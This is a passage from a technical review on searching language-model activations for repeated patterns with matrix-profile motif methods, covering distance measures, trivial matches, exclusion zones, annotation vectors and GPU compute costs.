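**Removing outlier dimensions** takes almost as little computation. Torrielli and colleagues select every dimension whose median size is more than ten times the median across all dimensions, once for each model and dataset. A median over tokens will miss a dimension that is enormous only at newlines, so one should also check each dimension's largest values. Removal has to come before any rescaling of the rows, because rescaling with the outliers present shrinks the rest of the row to almost nothing.

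Removing the large dimensions discards some information. In models trained to hide a secret word, the share of an activation's squared length held by those dimensions was often the best single signal for finding relevant tokens. But in three of the four models, the token that the best single signal ranked highest was a massive-activation token in every transcript, and its description was never relevant. A motif search also reports extremes, so it would probably have the same problem.

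**Scaling each dimension over the corpus** divides it by its standard deviation across all texts. Unlike z-normalisation, this uses the same divisor for every window, so a window that is flat compared with the rest of the corpus stays flat. But massive activations can inflate the divisor. If a dimension normally has a standard deviation of 1 but reaches 3,818 at one token in a thousand, its overall standard deviation is about 121, so scaling makes its normal variation very small. Scaling also amplifies noise in dimensions that vary little.

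**Whitening** rotates the activations to uncorrelated directions and scales each direction to the same variance, so a group of dimensions that move together is no longer counted many times in the distance. It requires the covariance of every pair of dimensions, about 8.4 million separate numbers for d = 4,096, and estimating them well takes a large corpus.

Whitening fails completely with too little data. If a 2,000-token text is whitened using only its own covariance in a 4,096-dimensional model, every pair of tokens ends up exactly the same distance apart, unless some activation vectors are exact combinations of others. This makes a motif search meaningless. Even with enough data, whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance, which may contain mostly noise. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing reduces this amplification.

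Removing the outliers and subtracting the mean should come first, since both take little compute and fix known problems. Whitening is worth trying only if a few groups of dimensions still dominate the distance. Jaca and colleagues compared several distances because no single one is standard for activations, and their main conclusions held for all of them. The same check makes sense for motifs, because a pair that is close under both cosine and mean-subtracted Euclidean distance is less likely to be an artefact of the distance, though it may still be an artefact of repeated text.

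| Distance | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Nothing; very large dimensions can dominate | When level and magnitude both matter and the outlier dimensions are gone |
| Euclidean after subtracting each window's mean | The level of each dimension | When topic or position shifts the level but amplitude matters |
| Z-normalised Euclidean | Level and amplitude in each dimension | For a few selected dimensions that clearly vary, in windows longer than about 16 steps |
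| Cosine, summed over steps | The length of each activation | When the average activation is small and there are no massive activations |
| Cosine after removing outlier dimensions and the corpus mean | Length, the shared direction, anything in the removed dimensions | As the default for residual-stream activations |
| Euclidean after whitening | The corpus mean, and which directions normally vary most | With a large corpus, when groups of correlated dimensions still dominate |

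## What counts as a motif, and which matches are trivial

In neural network activations, the closest matches are likely to come from shared openings, copied text and nearby windows on the same topic. The standard precaution is to exclude matches between windows that start within a few steps of each other, but this removes only a small part of these matches. The three common definitions of a motif can also lead to different windows being chosen from the same data.

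### Pairs and sets

Mueen and colleagues (2009) popularised the simplest definition, the motif pair. Windows a and b are the motif pair if

D(a, b) ≤ D(i, j) for every admissible pair of windows i and j.

This needs no threshold, so the search always returns something, even from random numbers. It also reveals nothing about a third or fourth occurrence.

Lin and colleagues (2002) had earlier defined motifs by counting, for every window, how many others lie within a chosen radius r of it. The window with the highest count is the centre of the 1-motif. The centre of the K-th motif is the window with the highest count among those more than 2r from all earlier centres, so no two motifs share a member. The radius is hard to choose for activations because typical distances between windows change with the layer, the window length and the number of dimensions.

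*Motiflets* fixes the size of the set instead. A k-motiflet is the set of k windows whose largest pairwise distance, called the extent, is as small as possible. (Here k is a number of windows, whereas K is a rank.)

Suppose we reduce each of ten non-overlapping windows to a single number, giving 0, 1, 90, 93, 100, 108, 110, 200, 204 and 208. The distance between two windows is then the difference between their numbers.

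| Definition | Setting | Windows returned |
|---|---|---|
| Motif pair | None | 0, 1 |
| 1-motif | r = 10 | 90, 93, 100, 108, 110 (centre 100) |
| 1-motif | r = 4 | 200, 204, 208 (centre 204) |
| Motiflet | k = 3 | 200, 204, 208 |
| Motiflet | k = 5 | 90, 93, 100, 108, 110 |

If the windows at 0 and 1 are copies of a legal disclaimer, and the five around 100 are a calculation that the model repeats with different numbers, a search for the closest pair returns the disclaimer. The 1-motif with r = 10 is the calculation, even though its outermost members are 20 apart, twice the radius.

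Motiflets are probably the best choice for showing that a computation recurs, because every member has to resemble every other and there is no radius to set. The size k can be chosen from the data. In the example, the smallest possible extent is 1 for two windows, 8 for three, 17 for four and 20 for five, then jumps to 108 for six, so five is a natural choice. The motif pair is still useful for a first look.

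Papers define "motif" differently. Dau and Keogh's *Matrix Profile V* uses it for the closest pair, while Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues use it for a single occurrence and call the whole group a motif set.

### Overlapping windows

Two eight-token windows that start at tokens 50 and 51 share seven of their eight rows. In a smooth recording they look almost the same, so the closest pair would nearly always be a window and its neighbour, which is the classic trivial match. To prevent this, Dau and Keogh bar each window from matching any that start within half a window length on either side, a range called the exclusion zone. They describe this setting as a heuristic, and STUMPY uses a quarter of the window by default. For eight-token windows, Dau and Keogh's setting bars start positions up to four tokens away, and STUMPY's bars those up to two away.

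Both settings still let some overlapping windows match. For example, two eight-token windows that start five tokens apart share three rows. Allowing overlap has little benefit for windows of 4 to 16 tokens, so an exclusion zone of at least m − 1 tokens, which rules out all overlap, is safer.

Lin and colleagues used a rule that adapts to the data. A match between two windows is trivial if every window starting between them is also within the radius of the first, meaning the series never left the radius and returned. This works for smooth recordings but not for activations that jump at every token. Shifting a window by one token may take it outside the radius, and shifting it by two may bring it back because the topic is the same. The rule would then count the window shifted by two as a real repeat.

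Overlap also undermines an obvious alternative to motif search, which is to cluster every window. Keogh and Lin (2005), in *Clustering of Time-Series Subsequences Is Meaningless*, compared cluster centres (the average window in each cluster) across different runs and data. Centres from two runs on the same series were hardly more alike than centres from unrelated series. They also tended to look like sine waves whatever the data.

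In the average of all the windows of a series, the first step is the mean of rows 1 to n − m + 1, the second is the mean of rows 2 to n − m + 2, and so on. With n = 2,000 rows and a window length of m = 8, each step is a mean of 1,993 rows and shares 1,992 of them with the next, so the average window is almost perfectly flat. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must average out to this flat window. Real patterns almost never satisfy that condition, so the centres cannot represent them faithfully.

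The same algebra holds for every column of an activation table, so clustering all of a text's eight-token windows is unsafe. Clustering single activations, as in the work described earlier, avoids the problem because single activations don't overlap. Keogh and Lin suggested finding motifs first and clustering only those, which leaves out most of the series.

### Shared openings, copied text and loops

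Two texts that begin with the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding, until the texts diverge, because later tokens cannot affect earlier activations. The identical first rows mentioned earlier are the shortest example.

The most common shared opening is a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. If 100 conversations start with the same 400-token system prompt, each contains the same 393 eight-token windows from it. The 4,950 pairs of conversations give about 1.9 million matches at distance zero. An exclusion zone doesn't help, because the matching windows come from different texts. Comparing the stored token IDs shows where the texts diverge, so one can drop the shared rows from all texts but one.

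Text copied within a document gives near matches instead of perfect ones, because the context before each copy differs. Copying is a computation too, but an ordinary string search finds copies far faster, so a motif search should leave out, or at least label, pairs that have the same token at most steps. One copied passage can also fill many places in a ranking. For example, a 40-token quotation contains 33 eight-token windows, each of which matches its counterpart in the copy. After finding a pair, the search should exclude the windows around both members before looking for the next pair.

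Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, plotted the path of a model's internal state as this happened. In their example, the path moves from ordinary text towards the start of the repeated phrase, then enters a region typical of repetition and stays there. The plot covers only coordinates they selected for telling repetition apart from other text, projected down to a few dimensions. It is good evidence that the model enters a distinct state, but it doesn't show that the full activations retrace the same path in each cycle.

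If activations nearly repeat whenever the text repeats, loops in the text will dominate the search results. In a 20-token phrase repeated 50 times, most windows have 49 near-copies, so a definition that ranks motifs by their number of matches would probably put the loop first. The usual exclusion zone doesn't remove these matches because the copies are 20 tokens apart, well outside it. Loops are easy to find in the token IDs, and they can be removed before the search by keeping only the first cycle of each.

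### How long activations stay alike

Two windows can also match simply because the text is still on the same subject. To quantify this, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, subtract the average activation and scale the rest so that its average squared length is 1. They define the autocorrelation c(s) as the average dot product between activations s tokens apart. The average squared distance between two activations s tokens apart is then 1 + 1 − 2c(s). For two windows of m tokens that start s tokens apart, it is

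2m(1 − c(s)).

Unrelated windows average 2m. With c(s) = 0.2, windows s tokens apart are therefore 20% closer in squared distance, without any repeated computation.

In five models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters, the autocorrelation summed over all gaps rose roughly steadily with depth. The median number of consecutive tokens for which an SAE feature stays active also rose, but levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. An exclusion zone long enough for an early layer may therefore be too short for a late one.

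In a test of whether persistent features contribute to the autocorrelation, removing one such feature's direction from the activations lowered autocorrelation within the stretch where the feature was active by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the corpus. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist changed the autocorrelation by at most 0.7%.

Part of the autocorrelation lasts for the whole text because it comes from the text's average activation. Cagnetta and Acevedo isolated this part by shuffling the token positions. Once it is removed by subtracting each text's average, the autocorrelation summed over gaps roughly levelled off in the second half of the network instead of rising throughout.

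*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures how feature signals fade, which gives an estimate in tokens. The score is 1 if the signal is still as strong as when the feature was active, and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. The control text joins sentences from different documents, which preserves the links within each sentence but breaks those between sentences.

In natural documents, the median score was clearly above zero at a gap of 512 tokens, the longest tested. In the control, it reached roughly zero well before that. The researchers fitted a power law to each curve, with the score proportional to τ^−0.32 in natural text and to between τ^−0.87 and τ^−0.92 in the control, where τ is the gap in tokens. The fitted curve for natural text falls to half its one-token value at a gap of about 9 tokens and to a tenth at about 1,300, which is beyond the range tested. With an exponent of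 −0.9, the control curve reaches the same levels at about 2 and 13 tokens.

These figures come from one layer in each of two fairly small models, and features vary widely around the median. The score also measures single features, whereas c(s) covers the whole activation, so the numbers can't be used directly to set an exclusion zone. But the large difference between the curves suggests that persistence has a short-lived component and a long-lived one.

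### Setting the exclusion zone

The short part reflects links within a sentence and mostly fades within about a dozen tokens, so an exclusion zone can cover it. The long part fades so slowly that a zone long enough to remove it would fill most documents. In long documents, subtracting the document's average activation works better, although it misses topic changes partway through. Subtracting each window's own average removes more of the effect of those changes, but has the drawback discussed earlier.

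How far the autocorrelation has to fall depends on how much the distances between unrelated windows vary. Suppose their squared distances have a standard deviation of 5% of the mean. If the autocorrelation c(s) is 0.2, a typical nearby window is four standard deviations closer than average. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the closest of 2,000 unrelated windows would usually be only about 3.4 standard deviations closer, so most nearest neighbours would come from just outside the exclusion zone. With c(s) = 0.05, a typical nearby window is only one standard deviation closer, which matters much less.

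If the autocorrelation were 0.2 at a gap of one token and faded as slowly as the natural-text curve, it would take 76 tokens to reach 0.05, compared with about 5 at the control's rate. Removing the long part first could therefore make the necessary zone much shorter.

No published work seems to have tested exclusion zones on activations, but these measurements suggest a procedure:

1. Subtract the document's average activation, then measure c(s) at the chosen layer for gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 tokens.
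2. Find the gap at which c(s) falls below the relative spread of squared distances between windows from unrelated texts. Use that gap or m − 1, whichever is larger.
3. Run the search and plot the gaps between matched windows. In a 2,000-token text, the 50 start positions just beyond the zone on each side make up about 5% of all positions. If 30% of the matches come from there, the zone is too short.

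Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a small transformer on artificial sentences built from nested units of 2, 4, 8 and more tokens. At a late layer, the autocorrelation dropped in steps at gaps of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, where these units ended. If real text behaves similarly, it might work better to exclude matches within the same sentence or paragraph than matches within a fixed number of tokens.

In a 512-token answer, an exclusion zone as long as 128 tokens prevents a window near the middle from matching about half of all windows. This would hide nearby repeats, such as a model carrying a digit twice in the same sum or treating four multiple-choice options alike. Matching windows only across different documents (an AB-join) needs no exclusion zone, although shared openings and topics can still produce unwanted matches.

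### Marking down boilerplate

Some repeats are real but uninteresting. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues call them off-target patterns and argue that finding them first shouldn't necessarily count as an error.

Frequent patterns have an advantage in a search for the closest pair because they form more pairs. In one heart recording shown by Dau and Keogh, two abnormal beats resemble each other more than most pairs of normal beats do. But the 14 normal beats form 91 pairs, and the closest of those is closer than the abnormal pair. Boilerplate in a text corpus has the same advantage, since a list heading that appears 50 times forms 1,225 pairs.

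Dau and Keogh's solution is the annotation vector, which gives each window a value from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (wanted). For window i, let MP_i be its nearest-neighbour distance in the matrix profile and AV_i its annotation. The corrected entry is

CMP_i = MP_i + (1 − AV_i) · max(MP).

Suppose a window is at distance 0.2 from its neighbour, in a text where the largest such distance is 5. An annotation of 1 leaves the window's distance at 0.2, an annotation of 0.9 raises it to 0.7, and an annotation of 0 raises it to 5.2, which ranks the window behind every window annotated 1.

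For activations, the simplest annotation is the share of a window's tokens that don't belong to known boilerplate. An eight-token window with six boilerplate tokens would get 0.25. If the boilerplate's exact wording varies, one can instead measure every window's distance to a known example. Dau and Keogh do this for the calibration signal in a heart recording, setting the annotation to 0 at every close match and for three window lengths on either side.

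The annotation vector formula changes how windows rank but not which neighbour each one is matched to. If an interesting window's nearest neighbour is boilerplate, the window stays matched to it, because the matrix profile stores only the nearest neighbour. Shared openings and loops should therefore be removed before the search, and the annotation vector used for material that is merely less interesting.

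In their main test, Dau and Keogh hid two similar patterns in each of 1,000 random walks and checked whether the top motif overlapped either pattern. An ordinary search succeeded 16.3% of the time. An annotation that favoured complex shapes raised this to 99.9%, while one based on how often the curve crossed zero reached only 38.7%. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues consider tests of this design unrealistically easy, because finding a real pattern in a random walk often amounts to telling random data from non-random data.

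A second test used patterns learned from one recording to detect mimicked epileptic seizures in others. Annotation raised the number of seizure segments detected from 1 to 52 out of 67, and false alarms rose from 1 to 3. This is better evidence because the test recordings were new, though Dau and Keogh admit that the experiment is somewhat contrived.

The researchers knew the right answer in both tests, but nobody knows it for activations. Once the matrix profile exists, changing the annotation takes a fraction of a second, so it is easy to keep adjusting it until the top motif looks convincing. For example, someone who marks down every window without digits will find motifs about arithmetic, whatever other patterns repeat in the activations.

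The best protection is to base the annotation only on the tokens, fix it before looking at any motifs, and report the top motifs both with and without it. Any baseline data should receive the same annotation, because otherwise a difference caused by the annotation would look like a property of the motif.

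## The matrix profile and what it costs at the scale of activations

An exact search over a million tokens at one layer, using every dimension, should take about a minute on a single graphics processor (GPU) if the distance is not z-normalised. The standard z-normalised algorithms handle each dimension separately and would need a couple of hours. On 40 GPUs, a billion tokens would take nearly three weeks with the faster method and several years with the slower one. These estimates are calculated from speeds measured on other data, since nobody seems to have timed such a search on activations.

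### What the matrix profile records

The distances from one window to every window in a sequence form that window's distance profile. The matrix profile keeps the smallest admissible entry of each distance profile, and the matrix profile index records where that entry was:

P(i) = the smallest D(i, j) over all admissible j

I(i) = the j that gives this smallest distance.

The matrix profile is named after the square matrix of distances between all pairs of windows, and it consists of the smallest admissible entry in each column. Keogh and Mueen write in *Time Series Data Mining Using the Matrix Profile* that storing this matrix for a series of a million values would take 4 terabytes. The algorithms avoid storing it by computing the distances a few at a time and keeping only two numbers per window, one for the profile and one for its index.

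For example, the series 0 1 3 1 0 0 2 0 1 3 1 0 has ten windows of length 3. We compare them by plain Euclidean distance and don't let overlapping windows match, so two windows can be neighbours only if they start at least three steps apart. The distance profile of the first window (0, 1, 3) then has three excluded entries followed by √11, √2, √10, 3, 0, 3 and √18. The smallest is 0, at window 8. Repeating this for every window gives the following table, whose last column is the matrix profile.

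| Window | Values | Nearest neighbour | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 3 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 1 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | 7 | √2 |
| 5 | 0 0 2 | 1 or 8 | √2 |
| 6 | 0 2 0 | 2 or 9 | √3 |
| 7 | 2 0 1 | 4 | √2 |
| 8 | 0 1 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 3 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 1 0 | 3 | 0 |

The zeros come from the stretch 0 1 3 1 0, which occurs twice. It is five values long, so it contains three windows and produces three tied motif pairs. Window 6 is the discord because it has the highest value.

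Nearest neighbours need not be mutual. Window 5 is closest to windows 1 and 8, but those two are closest to each other.

### Comparing prompts

A self-join matches the windows of a sequence with each other, as in the table. An AB-join finds the nearest neighbour in sequence B for every window of sequence A. The sequences can have different lengths, and Zimmerman, Kamgar and colleagues point out in *Matrix Profile XIV* that swapping them generally changes the result.

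Cutting the example series in half gives A = 0 1 3 1 0 0 and B = 2 0 1 3 1 0, with four windows each. The AB-join is 0, 0, 0, √2, and the BA-join is √2, 0, 0, 0. Each half has one window with no exact copy in the other, and the only nonzero distance in each join belongs to the unmatched window of the sequence it starts from.

With prompts, the difference can be much larger. Suppose A is a short addition problem and B is a long document that includes a similar problem. Most windows of A may have a close neighbour in B, even though most windows of B have none in A. Someone checking whether the model handles a new prompt in a familiar way should therefore search the reference texts for neighbours of the new prompt's windows. An AB-join of two 2,000-token texts compares about four million pairs of eight-token windows, twice as many as a self-join of either text.

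### How the algorithms avoid repeated work

The obvious method, computing every distance from scratch, quickly becomes impractical. In Yeh's example, a boiler reports its pressure once a minute for a year. Comparing every pair of week-long windows would take about 133 billion distance calculations, or 154 days at 0.0001 seconds each. The matrix profile algorithms cut the time to 1.2 hours on a desktop computer.

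Most of the work goes into dot products. The dot product of two windows, Q(i, j), multiplies their values step by step and adds the results. In one dimension, the correlation between two windows is

r = (Q(i, j) − mμ_iμ_j) / (mσ_iσ_j),

where μ and σ are each window's mean and standard deviation. This correlation determines the z-normalised distance, as shown earlier. Running totals of the values and their squares supply the means and standard deviations, so only Q is expensive.

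**MASS** (Mueen's Algorithm for Similarity Search) computes the dot products of one window with all the others at once. It reverses the window, pads it and the series with zeros to the same length, and takes the Fourier transform of both. It then multiplies the transforms entry by entry and applies the inverse Fourier transform to get the dot products. The running time grows as n log n, where n is the length of the series, and doesn't depend on the window length.

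**STAMP** runs MASS once per window and keeps the smallest distance found so far at each position. The total time grows as n² log n.

**STOMP** removes the logarithm. Moving both windows one step to the right drops one product from the sum and adds one:

Q(i, j) = Q(i−1, j−1) − t_(i−1)t_(j−1) + t_(i+m−1)t_(j+m−1),

where t_i is the i-th value of the series. In the example, windows 2 and 9 are both (1, 3, 1), so their dot product is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. For windows 3 and 10, one subtracts 1 · 1 and adds 0 · 0, which gives 10. Computing it directly gives the same answer, 9 + 1 + 0.

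This update takes one subtraction and one addition whether the window has eight steps or 8,000. Only the first pair on each diagonal of the distance matrix needs all m products. The total time therefore grows as n² and hardly depends on window length.

### What 4,096 dimensions cost

For activations, the simplest extension performs this update separately in each dimension and adds up the resulting distances. (Ranking the dimensions to find the ones that match best costs extra.)

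At two bytes per number, storing 4,096-dimensional activations from one layer takes 8.2 gigabytes for a million tokens and 8.2 terabytes for a billion. Keeping the activations from all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would take 262 gigabytes for a million tokens and 262 terabytes for a billion.

A million windows form about 5 × 10¹¹ distinct pairs. Comparing every pair in each of 4,096 dimensions takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. A billion tokens would take a million times as many, or 2 × 10²¹.

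The fastest published rate comes from SCAMP, a program that cuts the distance matrix into square tiles, sends them to separate GPUs and merges the results. Zimmerman and colleagues advertise a quintillion (10¹⁸) comparisons a day. *Breaking Computational Barriers to Perform Time Series Pattern Mining at Scale* (Zimmerman, 2019) describes the hardware, 40 Nvidia V100 GPUs rented from Amazon. Two jobs, each on a billion values of earthquake data, used about 375 GPU-hours apiece. One took 10 hours and cost about $620. The other cost $480 but took two and a half days because the machines it needed were in high demand.

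At a quintillion comparisons a day, a million tokens would take about three minutes and a billion tokens about 2,000 days. The advertised rate counts every pair twice, since a billion windows form only half a quintillion distinct pairs, but the faster job took 10 hours rather than a full day, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Running 4,096 such jobs one after another would take about 1,700 days and cost at least $2 million at the prices Zimmerman paid.

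Smaller machines can process a million tokens. A single V100 computed the matrix profile of a one-dimensional series of about a million values in 2.05 seconds, and a 72-core server took 32 seconds. At those rates, 4,096 dimensions would take 2.3 hours on the V100 and 36 hours on the server.

These estimates are probably optimistic for this method. SCAMP finds the nearest neighbour in a single series, whereas a search on activations must add up all 4,096 distances for a pair before comparing it with the closest pair so far. Zimmerman found that moving data within the GPU, not arithmetic, limited SCAMP's speed, and keeping thousands of running totals would mean moving more data.

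### A shortcut without z-normalisation

For plain Euclidean distance, one can add up the dimensions first and slide the window afterwards. Let x_i be the activation at token i, with all its dimensions, and let

E(i, j) = ‖x_i − x_j‖²

be the squared distance between two single tokens. The squared distance between two windows is the sum over their steps:

D²(i, j) = E(i, j) + E(i+1, j+1) + … + E(i+m−1, j+m−1).

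These m terms lie next to each other on one diagonal of the token-by-token matrix E. All the window distances are therefore moving sums along its diagonals, and each follows from the one before:

D²(i+1, j+1) = D²(i, j) − E(i, j) + E(i+m, j+m).

In one dimension, this is the update rule of AAMP, the algorithm for plain Euclidean distance mentioned earlier. Akbarinia and Cloez (2019) derive the rule in *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions*. Summing it over the dimensions gives the version for activations.

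In the example series, the squared differences between values four steps apart are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 0. Their moving sums of three are 2, 3, 3, 11, 11, 10. The first sum, 2, is the squared distance between windows 1 and 5, which matches the √2 in the table.

Matrix multiplication supplies E, because

E(i, j) = ‖x_i‖² + ‖x_j‖² − 2x_i·x_j,

and multiplying the activation table by its own transpose, XXᵀ, gives the dot product of every pair of tokens. The 4,096 dimensions matter only in this multiplication. The sliding step then handles one number per pair of tokens, as if the activations had a single dimension.

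GPUs are very fast at this operation. The V100 GPU has special circuits for it, called tensor cores, with a theoretical peak of 125 trillion operations a second, according to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018). Its ordinary cores reach about 15 trillion in single precision (four-byte numbers) and 7 trillion in double precision (eight-byte numbers), according to *Analyzing GPU Tensor Core Potential for Fast Reductions* (2019).

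A million tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, counting each multiplication and addition separately and computing only half of the symmetric matrix. One V100 would take 33 seconds at its peak speed, or about a minute at half that speed. The sliding step should add a few seconds, since SCAMP needed two seconds for a one-dimensional series of this length. For a billion tokens, 40 GPUs at half their peak speed would take about 19 days for the multiplication, compared with 1,700 days for the dimension-by-dimension method. Newer GPUs would be faster in both cases.

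At the smaller scale, searching one layer takes less computation than producing the activations. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so running the 8-billion-parameter model over a million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, four times as many as the search. The computation for the search grows with the square of the number of tokens and exceeds that of the forward pass beyond about four million tokens.

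The program can keep memory use manageable by working in tiles. A tile of 10,000 by 10,000 tokens takes 400 megabytes at four bytes per entry. The program computes the tile, forms the moving sums, updates the best distance for each window and discards the rest. Neighbouring tiles must overlap by m − 1 tokens so that no window is lost at the edges.

The shortcut covers most of the distances recommended earlier for activations:

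- **Cosine distance** works if one first scales every activation to length one, as described earlier. Removing outlier dimensions and the corpus mean happens before that and changes nothing in the search.
- **Whitening** also happens beforehand, so it works too.
- **Subtracting each window's mean** requires a second matrix multiplication. If μ_i is the average activation in window i, the new squared distance is D²(i, j) − m‖μ_i − μ_j‖². The extra term compares the window averages, so the cost roughly doubles.

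### Why z-normalisation rules it out

Per-dimension z-normalisation divides each dimension's contribution by σ_iσ_j, the product of its standard deviations in the two windows. This divisor differs between dimensions and changes whenever either window moves, so the program can't apply it after adding all 4,096 dimensions into a single dot product. It has to update a separate sum for each dimension as the windows slide, and combine the sums only after dividing.

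For short windows, one can avoid this by z-normalising each window, writing its md values as one vector, and multiplying the table of these vectors by its transpose. This gives the squared z-normalised distances summed over dimensions. For m = 8, each vector has 32,768 numbers, so the multiplication takes eight times as long, or about nine minutes for a million tokens on one V100 at half speed. The running time now grows with the window length, and the method doesn't work for distances that take a square root in each dimension before adding.

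### Rounding errors

The formula for E subtracts large numbers to get a small one, so it can be inaccurate for the closest pairs. If two activations have a squared length of 10,000 each and are a distance of 1 apart, the calculation is 10,000 + 10,000 − 19,999. Single precision is accurate enough for this, but it fails if an outlier dimension is still present. The largest activation value mentioned earlier, 3,818, has a square of about 14.6 million. At that size, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1 apart, which is as large as the squared distance itself. Removing the outlier dimensions before the search avoids this problem.

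The V100's tensor cores take two-byte inputs and add up the products in four-byte numbers. Activations are often stored as two-byte numbers, but subtracting the mean or rescaling creates new values that must be rounded again. This rounding changes each coordinate by at most about 0.05% for values in the two-byte format's normal range, which is too small to matter unless two windows are almost exact copies.

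In a moving sum, each update passes its rounding error on to the next. On one insect recording, Zimmerman found that an earlier GPU program in single precision returned correlations many times larger than 1. SCAMP limits this error by recomputing the starting values in every tile and subtracting means as it goes. Its largest single-precision error was 0.0003 on heart recordings but 0.64 on earthquake data, because a large earthquake exceeds the precision of four-byte numbers. An error of 0.64 makes the result useless. With two-byte arithmetic, SCAMP returned wrong motifs on many datasets.

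For windows of 4 to 16 tokens, it is simplest to add the m entries of E separately for each pair. Errors then don't carry over from one pair to the next, and the 16 or fewer additions are negligible next to the 4,096 multiplications that produce each entry.

### Stopping the search early

STAMP is an anytime algorithm, meaning that its profile is usable before it finishes, because it processes the windows in random order. Stopping early can make the distances too large but never too small. In Yeh's tests, the correct pair of earthquakes appeared after 0.25% of the calculations. A long repeat in a chimpanzee chromosome appeared after 0.021%, 18 seconds into a job that would take over a day to finish.

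The order of the search affects how soon motifs are found. STOMP works from left to right, and *The Matrix Profile* (Zhu, 2018) shows a series in which it still misses late motifs halfway through its run, while STAMP finds them after 10% of its run. Zhu's own algorithm, SCRIMP++, quickly approximates the matrix profile and then refines it until it is exact, using the same constant-time updates as STOMP.

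Activations probably won't give such early results. In a smooth recording, windows shifted by a few steps still match, so the search has many chances to find each repeat. If a match between activations disappears when one window shifts by a single token, a random-order search has to process one of the two exact windows to find it. It has a 19% chance of finding a given pair after processing 10% of the windows, and a 0.5% chance after 0.25%.

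A motif with many members is easier to find, because processing any one member reveals its matches with all the others. If a motif has 50 members, the chance of having processed at least one is 39% after processing 1% of the windows and 99.5% after 10%. Stopping early is therefore reasonable when looking for frequent computations, but not when looking for rare pairs.

### Approximate indexes

The main alternative to a full search is an approximate nearest-neighbour index, a data structure used to find a few likely neighbours for each window without comparing most pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, gives similar windows the same code with high probability and compares only windows that share a code.

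Seismologists have used hashing to look for repeated earthquakes. Zimmerman reports that hashing was about 143 times faster than direct comparison on a week of data, but it missed some events, returned false ones and needed careful tuning. Yeh repeated the search with STOMP in 1.7 hours, compared with 9.5 days for direct comparison. That is about 134 times faster, with no missed pairs, although the computers may have differed.

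In *Time Series Data Mining*, Keogh (2023) argues that methods claimed to speed up motif search only look fast because the tests are easy. If someone plants two identical copies of a pattern in random data, the pair stands out and a program can find it without examining most other pairs. In purely random data, no pair stands out, so finding the closest one takes time proportional to n².

Keogh, who helped invent the matrix profile, compared SCRIMP++ with Attimo, an approximate method, on series of 100,000 values with a planted pair. SCRIMP++ took 19.5 seconds whether the pair was identical or noisier. Attimo took 1.8 seconds with the identical pair and 4.6 hours with the noisier one. This is only one artificial example of each kind, so it doesn't show how often real data cause such a slowdown, but it does show that a speed measured on strong motifs may not hold for weak ones.

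This is a serious concern for activations because copied text and shared openings produce strong motifs, while the same computation on different words probably produces a weak one. An index could find the boilerplate quickly but slow down or miss pairs when searching for the repeated computations, which are the motifs of interest.

Indexes also lose some advantages of sliding windows. Storing each eight-token window as a separate vector takes eight times the space, or 66 gigabytes for a million tokens. The nearest results will often be the window itself and the 14 windows that overlap it, so a search must request at least 16 neighbours to guarantee one that doesn't overlap.

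For a million tokens, the exact search takes about a minute, so none of this seems worthwhile. For a billion tokens, an index may be the only practical option. To check the index, one can run the exact search on a random sample of windows and count how many of their true nearest neighbours the index missed. Comparing 1,000 windows with a billion others takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per step of the window, or roughly 17 minutes for eight-token windows on one V100 at half its peak speed.

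## Motifs that involve only some of thousands of dimensions

A computation may involve only a few dozen of a layer's 4,096 dimensions, and a search that compares all of them can miss its repeats. For sensor recordings, data miners let the search pick the best-matching dimensions for each pair of windows. With thousands of dimensions, however, some will match almost any pair by chance. A single coordinate of the residual stream may also have no meaning of its own, so picking dimensions makes more sense for the neurons inside a layer or for SAE features. Nobody seems to have tried this on neurons, SAE features or the residual stream.

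### How other dimensions hide a motif

In *Matrix Profile VI*, Yeh, Kavantzas and Keogh planted the same pattern twice in each of two artificial series, then added random walks (series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step) as extra dimensions. A search over all dimensions still found the pattern with one random walk added, but with eight it did about as well as guessing, averaged over 100 trials.

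The main example from real data is a 40-second motion-capture recording of a boxer, with 38 dimensions that describe the movement of his joints. When the search used all 38, it matched an uppercut with a blocking and dodging movement. When it used only the best three, from the right upper arm, the right forearm and the left thigh, it matched a cross (a straight punch with the dominant hand) with the cross inside a two-punch combination. The two crosses were nearly identical, but the other hand and the footwork differed enough to hide the match when all 38 dimensions were used.

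A match in only a few activation dimensions would be hard to detect from the total distance across all of them. Suppose two eight-token windows match perfectly in ten of 4,096 dimensions and are unrelated in the rest. Their total squared z-normalised distance is then, on average, only 0.24% smaller than for an unrelated pair. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the totals for unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 0.59% of the mean, so the match can't be distinguished from chance variation. Among the two million pairs of windows in a 2,000-token text, the closest would be about 2.9% closer than average by chance. About 120 dimensions would have to match perfectly to equal that.

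Using every dimension can also find real motifs. Yeh and colleagues split a pop song into 32 frequency bands and found the repeated chorus when they used all 32, and a repeated drum pattern when they used the best two.

### How mSTAMP picks the dimensions

Yeh and colleagues call their algorithm mSTAMP. For each pair of windows, it computes the z-normalised distance in every dimension separately and sorts the d distances from smallest to largest. It then averages the first k of them, for every k from 1 to d:

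D_k(i, j) = (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_k) / k,

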